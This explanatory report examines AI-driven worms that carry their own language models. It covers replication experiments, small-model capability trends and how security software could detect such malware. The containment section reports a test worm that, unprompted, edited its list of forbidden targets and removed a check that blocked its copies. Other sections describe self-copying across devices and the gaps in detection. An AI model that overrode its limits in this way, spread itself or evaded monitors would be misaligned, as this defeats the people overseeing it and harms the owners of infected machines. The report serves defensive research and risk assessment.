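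They also argue that a copy every 30 to 60 minutes could outpace defenders, citing a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair to defenders because the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, including quiet ones, while a worm that keeps copying very large files gives them many more chances to notice it.

Guan and colleagues say they made every machine vulnerable on purpose, to test whether the model could reason about unfamiliar weaknesses. In their view, the limits apply to their early prototype, not to this kind of threat. They also argue that such a worm would change the economics of attacks. Skilled attackers have usually saved tailored attacks for valuable targets because each one takes time, while traditional worms are cheap but inflexible. A worm that used stolen hardware to tailor its attacks would cost the attacker nothing extra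 per victim.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that an old laptop in a basement or a computer in a coffee shop used to be safe partly because no human attacker would bother with it. Once attacks cost almost nothing, he said, such machines become useful for reaching better targets. He also stressed that a human still has to launch the worm.

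The reply is convincing about adaptation, because the worm found and exploited many different weaknesses, and that ability doesn't depend on the whole network being vulnerable. It is less convincing about the paper's claim that the threat is already "self-sustaining". Whether a worm sustains itself depends on how many machines are vulnerable, how many have suitable GPUs and how quickly defenders respond, and all three conditions favoured the worm in the trials.

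Papernot told The Star that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system", but the team's advice to divide networks gives more reason for hope. Even an imperfectly divided network can slow a worm that took five days to reach half of an undefended one.

### Containment and secrecy

Guan and the Toronto team had to make sure that their worm couldn't escape. They assumed it would take full control of any virtual machine it infected, so they put the safeguards on the host computers, which it couldn't access. These safeguards blocked traffic to the internet and supplied stored copies of any software the worm tried to download. Another check prevented the worm from starting outside the test environment, mainly to avoid accidents.

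Several incidents showed that safeguards within the worm's reach would not have been enough. In some, the worm edited a list of machines it was forbidden to attack. In others, it removed a check in its own code that was stopping its copies from starting. Nobody had told it to do either, and the outer safeguards held each time.

In one run, the researchers accidentally included the network's management passwords with the worm's files, and the worm spread very quickly. They tried to shut down every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. They left this run out of their results. A later review found a minor gap in the firewall rules that would have let an infected machine send one-way messages to a few services on its host. These were small failures by a careful team, and another group might have weaker outer safeguards.

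Guan and colleagues consulted their university and several Canadian government bodies before publishing. They withheld the model's name, parts of the harness and other details that could help someone rebuild the worm. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. They won't release the code publicly, but are working on a process for vetted researchers to request access, and they plan to publish the test environment so that others can study defences in it. Air and colleagues did publish their experimental software and records of their runs.

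The Toronto team withheld the model's name as a precaution, so outsiders can't tell how small it was, repeat the trials with a smaller one or check how much of the success came from the harness. Vetted access could solve this if enough independent researchers get it.

The team argues that publishing is justified because criminals and governments are probably doing similar work, and defenders can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. Papernot told eNCA that developers should have to report security incidents, because the public now learns only what AI companies choose to release. Without such reports, academics have to spend time working out what the threat looks like before they can start on defences.

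## Can cheap household devices run and pass on a model?

Cheap household devices can run a language model, but a capable one runs extremely slowly on them, and nobody has shown such devices passing one on by themselves. The main evidence comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They asked whether a worm with its own model needs expensive GPUs like those in the Palisade and Toronto experiments.

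They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They based this on three main experiments, each of which used a different model and different hardware to test a different part of the problem. No model spread itself across real television boxes in any of the experiments.

### A model on 15 television boxes

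In the hardware test, researchers checked only whether very cheap devices could run a fairly capable model at all. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a 26B version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model.

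Together the 15 boxes cost about $825, as much as a decent laptop, and generated 0.39 tokens a second. This version of Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion parameters per token, so a recent laptop with enough memory could in theory run it at around 50 tokens a second, more than 100 times faster than the boxes.

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model is nearly useless for chat and very slow as an agent. In the earlier example of a 40-step programming job, the model has to write 20,000 tokens, which would take the boxes about 14 hours, plus the time to read the files and error messages.

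The test conditions were favourable too. The researchers set up the boxes themselves and connected them to one local network, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Few homes contain 15 such boxes, so a worm would probably have to link boxes in different homes over the internet, where delays are longer. People also switch their boxes off. Since each box held only a piece of the model, losing one would presumably stop that copy unless another box could replace it.

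A much smaller model can run on a single cheap device. In a harmless test, Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a 1B model on a home-automation board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second while the board kept doing its normal job. On six simple prompts, it passed six of eight checks. When asked to switch on a garage light, it produced the command, although the light wasn't one of the three devices it was allowed to control.

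Saxton also had a 4B version of the model ready, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the board had only 3 free. Saxton's conclusion that computing power is no longer the hard part seems right for simple commands, but not for an intrusion. The model that fit on the board couldn't reliably keep to a list of three devices, while a model with a better chance of planning an attack needed a roomful of boxes and ran about 30 times slower.

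### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Even programmers can find it frustrating to get a language model running on a new machine, because the software has to suit its processor, operating system and memory. A worm that carried its own model would face this problem on every new kind of device. Conventional malware usually needs a programmer to adapt it to each kind of device in advance.

In the setup test, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. 华尔街见闻 reports that these included a Jetson Nano (a small computer board), a Mac and a PC with a high-end gaming card. Zhou and Freeman cite this result as evidence that a worm carrying a model, unlike other malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own.

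This is the study's most impressive result for a small model. Hortea and colleagues had found that models under 2 billion parameters often failed to write even one short program, while here a 9B model handled several kinds of machine and the errors each produced. But the model started with access to the hardware, so the test is no evidence that it could break in.

The figure of eight out of nine also overstates how reliable the process was. Nolan reports that small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation. Both figures can be right if the first counts every type of hardware on which the model eventually succeeded. When models left notes for later copies, the success rate rose to 84% in the best generation. The improvement matters because small models are usually bad at recovering from errors, and a later copy that can read how an earlier one solved a problem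 doesn't need to be as good at solving it again.

Qwen3.5-9B installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory in one of the television boxes. Success on a gaming PC is therefore weak evidence that a 9B model could install itself, or a similar model, on the cheapest devices.

### Copying across eight emulated devices

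Only the copying test covered the whole process. Zhou and Freeman ran software that imitates Android devices on eight cloud computers, behind a firewall that contained the experiment. They planted a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each.

GLM-5.2, the large Chinese open-weight model that had done well in intrusion tests, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Excluding the device where each trial began, the worm spread to 34 of 35 possible targets.

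That success rate is far higher than in the Toronto experiment, where about a third of attempts to take over a machine worked. The main reason is probably that GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in, because each emulated device had an open network port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2 was too big for the target devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the model ran on a separate server throughout. It installed an 8B model on the devices, so the model that did the planning never copied itself. An attack like this would still depend on a server that defenders could take down.

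No other open-weight model in the test completed the process. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

In Palisade's result from May, a 27B model copied itself to three servers in a row, but under easier conditions. It had each target's address and a data-centre GPU to run on, while the models in the Anthropic test had to find the other devices and get a model running on much weaker hardware. A small model can therefore sometimes complete the whole process, but the only published example needed hardware that no household device has.

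### What no experiment joined together

| Experiment | Who or what did the work | Hardware | Had to break in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | The researchers | 15 real boxes | No | A 26B model ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setup | A 9B model | Nine types of hardware | No | An 8B model ran on eight of them |
| Copying | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Eight emulated devices | No | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

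The worm Zhou and Freeman warn about would have to use a small model for planning, run on real household devices, get past whatever security those devices have, and complete every step from finding a target to starting the next copy. Each experiment left out at least two of these conditions, and none required a break-in. The authors acknowledge this, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

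Success on separate tasks can badly overstate what a model can do when it has to combine them. The UK's AI Security Institute cautioned that even a model that passed every task in RepliBench, its earlier set of tests for self-replication skills, might not manage the whole process. The seven leading models it tested did well at tasks such as using cloud computing providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

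On cheap devices, problems at one stage also make the other stages harder. A weaker model makes more mistakes and so needs more attempts, each of which could take days on a group of television boxes. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes but need more boxes, which the worm would have to capture before it could start another copy. None of the three experiments measured this combined effect, which could matter more than the success rate at any single stage.

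Better small models could close part of the gap without any new research on household devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. A small model that good could replace the separate server in the copying test, but the hardware would still limit its speed, and it would still have to get past real security.

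### How slowly it would spread

Zhou and Freeman say that such a worm might spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. The reason is the time needed to set up inference. According to their estimates, as reported by 虎嗅网, a single setup without further optimisation would take 71 to 150 hours (about three to six days) for the 26B model and 28 to 51 hours (about one to two days) for the 9B model.

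A worm that began with one group of 15 boxes could still reach two million boxes after about 17 doublings. That would take about seven weeks at three days per doubling, or more than three months at six days. This illustration assumes that the worm never runs out of targets and that nobody removes it from any device. WannaCry hit much of the world within a day, so defenders would have far more time to respond to a worm on television boxes, provided they noticed it.

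A worm that ran its model on captured boxes would gain computing power with each new group of boxes, so its growth could at least compound. That was not the case in the Toronto trials, where all the copies shared one pool of GPUs.

Malware wouldn't gain very much computing power by running its model on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman compared their boxes with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of infected devices under an attacker's control) of more than two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26B model. 华尔街见闻 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be only about 52,000, so the estimate seems to assume somewhat faster groups. It also assumes that boxes scattered across the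 world would work together as well as 15 boxes on one local network.

Forty H100s would cost perhaps $1 million to $1.6 million, and an attacker could rent them for much less. The Toronto team used 30 GPUs for its experiment. Buying or renting GPUs would therefore be an easier way to get computing power than infecting two million homes. The advantage of infecting homes would be that the copies are hard to remove. Zhou and Freeman argue that such a worm would be difficult to shut down because it has no central point to switch off, whereas authorities can disrupt many botnets by seizing their control servers.

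That argument is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Nobody tried to remove the worm from the eight emulated devices, and the experiments relied on a central server to run GLM-5.2. A group of devices that must all work together is also more fragile than a botnet in which each device works alone.

### Engineered to succeed?

The study drew sharp criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that access to the target machines had been "deliberately left unauthenticated." In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't achieve what its headline claimed. He argued that the tests showed no self-replication, no hacking and no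 agency.

The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. It also records a more favourable view from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer objects that the models were told to spread, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks they chose to escape. The objection matters much less for malware, because a criminal who released a worm would also tell it to spread. Zhou and Freeman invite confusion about whether the models chose to escape by presenting their work as part of a longstanding concern about models that deploy and spread themselves without human control. The experiments are better evidence of what an attacker could do with a model than of what a model would do unprompted.

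The objection about access is more serious, although the researchers had already conceded it. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also reported that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. Missing or default logins are common on cheap devices, so open access is realistic for some of them. But a test in which every device is open can't show how many a worm would reach in an ordinary home or office. The experiments at Palisade and Toronto did require models to break in, and they show that open-weight models can exploit planted weaknesses, but they didn't measure a success rate for television boxes.

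Kurtzer is right that no model in the study replicated itself in the strict sense, since GLM-5.2 copied a different model. The study's title says that AI models "may be capable" of self-replicating without a data centre, which sounds like a claim about present models. The evidence better fits the weaker claim in the study's first sentence, that small models may be months away from doing this. Even then, the evidence is stronger for the ability to carry out the steps than for the ability to survive on real devices.

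Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, a feature for Engadget. Kimwolf supports that view, because it captured more than two million devices without a language model to direct it. Attackers can already take over cheap devices in large numbers by faster and simpler means than a language model. A model would mainly add the ability to deal with devices the malware's author had never seen. The setup test is direct evidence of that ability, but some of its hardware was far more powerful than a television box, and the 9B model didn't have to break into any of it.

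## How fast is the size of a capable model falling?

On general tests in 2025, models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are probably further behind on long tasks such as intrusions, though there is less evidence on those tasks.

That lag is different from the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Reports that open models are catching up usually describe this second gap, and the models on both sides of it are far too large for a laptop. When the best open-weight model improves, an attacker with a rented server benefits at once, but malware that has to run its model on an office PC does not benefit until the same ability fits into a much smaller model.

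### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from AISI's narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, the long cyber range, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI puts less weight on the range comparison because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

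The gap between closed and open-weight models may widen again. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Estimates of the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models depend on the tests used. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. It also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, while AISI found it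 shrinking. Both findings could be right, because AISI tested only hacking and *How far behind are open models* seems to predate GLM-5.2.

All these estimates give the age of the closed models that open-weight models match now. Open-weight models may take more or less time to match today's best models. Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 8 points and found that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, they will need about seven months to gain those 8 points.

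None of this progress requires models to get smaller. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 372 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 23 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Prices can also fall faster than model sizes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but a company can cut the price of a huge model by running it more efficiently or serving many customers at once. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at a cyber range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, yet V4-Pro is much too large for an ordinary device.

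### How soon small models match large ones

The estimate of 6 to 12 months comes from Epoch AI, which looked at models that fit on a single top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes the lag as a year or less on several measures, including tests of science and general knowledge. The RTX 5090 costs around $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, far more than the graphics cards in most gaming PCs. The lag should be longer for a typical office laptop.

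Epoch's data give some idea of how much longer. The table uses scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions on which random guessing would score about 25%. The last two columns match each small model with an earlier closed model that had a similar score.

| Small model | Parameters | Released | Score | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | April 2024 | 30% | GPT-4, June 2023 | 10 months |
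| Qwen2.5 32B | 33B | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 33B | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | 8B | May 2025 | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 months |
| Hunyuan 4B | 4B | August 2025 | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months |

A 33B model matched o1-mini after four months, an 8B model after eight and a 4B model after eleven. The size needed for a score of about 61% fell roughly eightfold in less than seven months. If the size needed for hacking fell that fast, the memory shortage would hardly slow this kind of malware. But these scores come from a single multiple-choice test, which doesn't require a model to carry out a task.

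A more recent comparison gives a lag near the top of Epoch's range. In February 2026, Alibaba released a model with 35 billion parameters, slightly above this report's limit for a small model. The hosted version scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had achieved 11 months earlier. The margin of error on that score extends from below OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, to above GPT-5, from August 2025, so the true lag could be less than 7 months or more than 14.

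### Will small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic predicted in October that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete their copying test, provided these models kept improving at their "historical rate". According to Nolan, they based this on how quickly small open-weight models had improved in the past. Zhou and Freeman expect malware that spreads with a small model to become possible soon after small models catch up.

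The forecast is ambitious. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to match GLM-5.2, which is about 25 times its size, within roughly six months of GLM-5.2's release in June.

It is still consistent with Epoch's general trend. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If small models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, they should reach that level between May 2026 and February 2027, a range that includes the end of 2026.

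The result depends heavily on the lag. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. If the same were true of small models, they would catch up with GLM-5.2 between late 2026 and early 2028. This rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's date is an early estimate.

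A model can improve a good deal without growing. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.1, which came out about two months earlier, but it scored 11 points higher on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. It used 43,000 tokens per task to do so, up from 26,000. In a data centre, the extra tokens mainly raise the cost. On the laptop in the earlier example, a 27B model would take at least an hour and 40 minutes to write 43,000 tokens. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 by reasoning at the same length could fit on the laptop but still be too slow for a worm.

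None of the models with 30 billion parameters or fewer in Anthropic's October tests had caught up. It is unclear whether a newer small model has done so since, and general scores can't show whether one has. Epoch AI's data includes scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so a 32B model from July 2025 and GLM-5.2, a year later, both have a score of 51, though GPT-5 scored 69 on the older version. Running the newest small models through the same copying test would be a better check.

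### Why general scores can mislead about long tasks

Open-weight models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests this may be partly because developers train them, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the public tests. Another possible reason is that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

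Small models may be especially prone to this problem because developers often train them by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's outputs. The two DeepSeek models in the table were trained this way. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. Malware would meet many unusual situations, since no two company networks are the same.

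A high score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The gap in the 17-benchmark analysis was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper contrasts R1 with newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay for. The best closed models also do worse at real work than their scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

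General scores may also miss much of what a larger model can do. Alibaba's 35B model and a 397B model from the same family, released the same month, are only 1.2 points apart on Epoch AI's index, equal to about a month of progress at the frontier. But in Palisade's copying experiments, a 122B model from this family sometimes copied itself successfully, while the 35B model never did. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were few runs and the harnesses may have differed, but it is consistent with size mattering more for long tasks than for short questions.

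#### Knowledge that doesn't fit

A small model also stores fewer facts. Better training can improve its reasoning, but can't make it hold as many facts as a larger one. It is most likely to lack details that rarely appear in training data, such as the settings of an old printer or an obscure business program. Multiple-choice tests partly hide this weakness, because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it.

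A model with an internet connection can look up what it doesn't know, so the missing knowledge matters less. But malware has the most reason to carry its own model when the infected machine can't reach the internet. Stored reference material could supply some of the missing knowledge, although the small models in the Linux study often lacked the background to use the guidance they received.

#### Errors that add up

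Suppose an office assistant has to complete a 20-step form and fails if it makes a single mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes about 36% of forms (0.95²⁰). An assistant that is right 98% of the time completes about 67%. A test of single steps would show only a three-point difference between the two, even though the second finishes nearly twice as many forms.

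Recovering from mistakes matters even more. If the 95% assistant noticed every mistake and retried that step once, with the same chance of success, it would get each step right 99.75% of the time and complete about 95% of the forms. Small models are often bad at recovering, as the intrusion tests showed, so their scores on short tasks are likely to overstate what they can do on long ones.

Even for a very large open-weight model, reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested Kimi K2. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 58 minutes, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 15 minutes.

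A person can make up for some of this unreliability, but malware that runs on its own has nobody to supervise it. Another commenter, who programs with both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27B model, finds that the smaller one automates a lot of boring work but needs close supervision.

The same arithmetic means that small models could suddenly become useful to attackers after an improvement that looks minor on a benchmark. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes a similar jump in a model that looked like a routine update but turned out to be useful for many more things than its predecessor. Because general scores may give little warning of such a jump, evaluators need to test new small models directly on long tasks.

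## Would anyone notice a language model running on an infected machine?

A company that monitors its computers closely would probably notice malware running its own language model, but a household probably wouldn't. These judgements rest on expert opinion, tests of related attacks, and experience with an older kind of malware that also steals computing power. No one seems to have published a test of malware with a locally run model against commercial security software, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

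Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on each computer (endpoint telemetry), such as which programs start other programs, which files appear and which addresses each program contacts. A central system raises an alert when these records match a known attack pattern or look unusual for that computer. Some products can also stop a program or disconnect a computer automatically. Network equipment and login systems provide further records.

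### The file, the transfer and the load

Malware that carries a model has to put a large file on the machine, usually several gigabytes. Splunk publishes a detection rule that raises an alert when files in common model formats appear on a computer. Another Splunk rule, *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, detects the launch of well-known programs for running models. Both rules can reveal "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval. Ordinary telemetry contains the records these rules need, but the rules alone don't show how much malware they would catch or how many harmless programs they would flag.

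Copying the file to another machine may be more conspicuous than storing it. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who commented on the Toronto worm, also commented on Palisade's copying experiments. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". O'Reilly expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". Experts who spoke to Live Science also thought moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

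Their argument is strongest for the larger models in those experiments. Over a one-gigabit office network, a 27B model at 4 bits takes under two minutes to copy and a 9B model about 36 seconds. People often download files of that size, including Chrome's built-in model. The direction of the transfer can still look suspicious, because laptops rarely need to send several gigabytes to each other, and even more rarely to a printer.

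A running model occupies memory and keeps the processor busy, for more than an hour in the earlier laptop example. EDR software and ordinary administration tools can record this load. The user may also notice it, because the fans speed up, the battery drains and other programs slow down. If the model doesn't fit in memory, constant reading from disk can make the whole computer hard to use.

A smaller model affects the user less, as Google's requirements for Chrome's built-in model suggest. There doesn't seem to be a study of how often people notice or report unexpected AI work on their computers. Nobody will hear the fans of a server in a locked room, so detection there depends on telemetry.

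### The break-in itself

A worm also has to find other machines, test them for weaknesses and break in, whatever the size of its model. These activities leave the same kinds of evidence as a human intruder does, and security teams have been looking for that evidence for decades.

The Toronto worm left consistent traces of this kind. Guan and colleagues list regular connections to unusual network ports, new login keys that the worm added to machines, and the same stolen logins turning up on one machine after another. They describe these as concrete targets for network monitoring and intrusion detection. But the test network had no security software, so the trials didn't test whether a company would have acted on the traces in time. They also caution that an attacker's version might leave fewer traces.

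The worm's mistakes would have given defenders more evidence of an attack. It tried and failed to take over a machine about six times a day, and a single failure can involve many commands, crashed programs and rejected logins.

A smaller model would probably make more mistakes, since small models tend to repeat approaches that have already failed. It would therefore leave less evidence of one kind and more of another:

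| Evidence | With a smaller model | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Model file and its transfer | Much less | EDR and network records |
| Memory and processor use | Less | EDR records |
| Heat and slowness | Less | In front of the user |
| Unusual programs and commands | About the same, or more | EDR records |
| Scanning, failed break-ins and reused logins | Probably more | EDR, network and login records |

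The last two rows are inferences from how small models behave in tests, because nobody has compared the traces that models of different sizes leave. If they are right, using smaller models will weaken O'Reilly's argument about transfers but won't make an intrusion hard to detect. More capable small models would be a bigger problem for defenders, because they would make fewer mistakes and leave a smaller file.

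### What happened with mining malware

The closest precedent is malware that mines cryptocurrency. Like malware with its own language model, it puts a heavy and lasting load on the infected machine. Mining means performing long calculations in return for a chance of new coins. It uses a lot of electricity, so criminals infect other people's computers and leave the owners to pay for it.

Miners have often gone unnoticed despite that load. On 15 May 2017, three days after WannaCry appeared, the security company Proofpoint reported that a miner called Adylkuzz had been spreading through the same exploit since at least 2 May. Proofpoint thought it might have reached hundreds of thousands of machines. Its researchers had connected a vulnerable computer to the internet to study WannaCry, but Adylkuzz infected it instead. The miner slowed computers down and cut off access to shared folders. Some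 large organisations noticed network problems that Proofpoint thought Adylkuzz might have caused, but they had attributed them to WannaCry.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined about 1.2 million malicious mining programs from 2007 to 2019 and linked more than 4.4% of all Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with criminals, to illicit mining. Security companies had clearly been finding these programs, since there was a collection to study. But criminals could hardly have mined that much if owners had quickly noticed every infected machine.

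Processor load turned out to be a poor signal by itself. In *MineSweeper*, a 2018 study of cryptocurrency miners hidden in web pages, Konoth, Vineti and colleagues judged rules based on processor use insufficient and instead looked for the distinctive calculations in mining code. Microsoft and Intel applied a related idea in 2021, when Microsoft's commercial EDR software began using measurements from inside Intel processors to recognise the pattern of activity that mining produces.

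Malicious language models would be harder to detect from their calculations than cryptocurrency miners are. Few office computers have a legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency, so recognising the calculation is almost enough to establish that something is wrong. But a browser's writing assistant or a program that transcribes meetings uses the same arithmetic as a malicious language model. A detector could therefore correctly identify a running model without establishing whether it was malicious.

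Miners also usually connect to a mining pool, a server that combines the work of many machines and shares out the reward. Defenders can watch for connections to known pools, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could estimate criminals' earnings because pools publish their payments. A model running on the victim's machine needs no such server, and it earns no coins for researchers to trace.

In other respects, malware with its own model should be easier to catch than a miner. Its files are usually hundreds or thousands of times larger. A worm that plans its own intrusions also has to keep attacking new machines, whereas a miner can make money on a single computer. The record of mining malware therefore suggests that people overlook slow computers, but it is weaker evidence that a company would overlook a worm.

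### When running a model is normal

Legitimate AI use is making unexpected AI programs harder to pick out. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how a company could find AI agents that its employees had set up without approval. According to the paper, monitoring network traffic doesn't reveal local models, because a program that queries a model on the same computer sends nothing over the network. Lists of installed software can also miss an agent, since it may be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody had to install.

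Behaviour alone doesn't show that a program is an AI agent either. An agent typically keeps a connection open and runs commands, but so do many programming tools and administrators' scripts. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 harmless agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and repeated each test five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent.

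Canale and Soulis's own detector flagged none of the twins and found each agent in most of that agent's runs. It succeeded by combining evidence of a program's behaviour with evidence of its identity, above all by checking whether the program was contacting a known AI service. It also used settings files, installed software and Windows' records of past activity. Malware with a local model has no AI service to contact, so these results may not apply to it. They also say their test was too small to rank detectors, and none of their agents was malicious.

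The detector takes a snapshot, normally once an hour, and it found an agent that ran only intermittently in about one scan in three. That rate is less discouraging for a slow worm, which can be scanned many times as it spreads. The Toronto worm took days to spread, and if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight hourly scans would find the agent at least once 96% of the time. Real scans aren't fully independent. EDR software that records continuously should miss less of this intermittent activity.

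Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's finding that 43% of nearly 10,000 software developers' environments had two or more AI coding environments. Most such tools send their requests to a company's servers, so the figure is better evidence of how common agent-like behaviour is than of how many computers run their own models. The vendor also reports that security teams know of only about a third of the AI in their organisations.

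Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 computers run a language model for legitimate reasons, and one other runs a model because it is infected. A perfect detector of running models would produce 501 alerts. If the company had already listed 490 of the legitimate computers, its staff would have 11 alerts left to check. If it had listed only a third of them, 334 alerts would remain, and the staff would probably not investigate them all, even though the detector was just as accurate.

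### Tests against commercial security software

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, a program that automatically breaks into customers' networks to find weaknesses. They ran NodeZero on a laboratory network of seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial EDR product.

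In early trials, Defender locked the laboratory's user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal logins and move to other computers. Several runs in a row produced almost no results. This hindered Prinos and Brush, who were trying to compare ways of configuring Defender, so they began clearing its alerts after each experiment so that the next attack could proceed.

This is encouraging evidence that commercial software can interrupt an automated intrusion without waiting for an analyst. But Defender had already been exposed to the attack. Alerts had built up from previous runs, and it already rated the machines as high risk. NodeZero also ran from a separate machine, so the protected computers had no model file for Defender to find and no heavy inference to measure. The trials tested only whether Defender could respond to evidence of the break-in.

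Other studies that Prinos and Brush cite are less reassuring. Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven commercial EDR products against four simulated attacks by skilled intruders, and most products neither blocked nor recorded most of the attacks. Virkud and colleagues found in 2024 that the rules in three products covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks. A product that covered a technique could still miss a real attack that used it.

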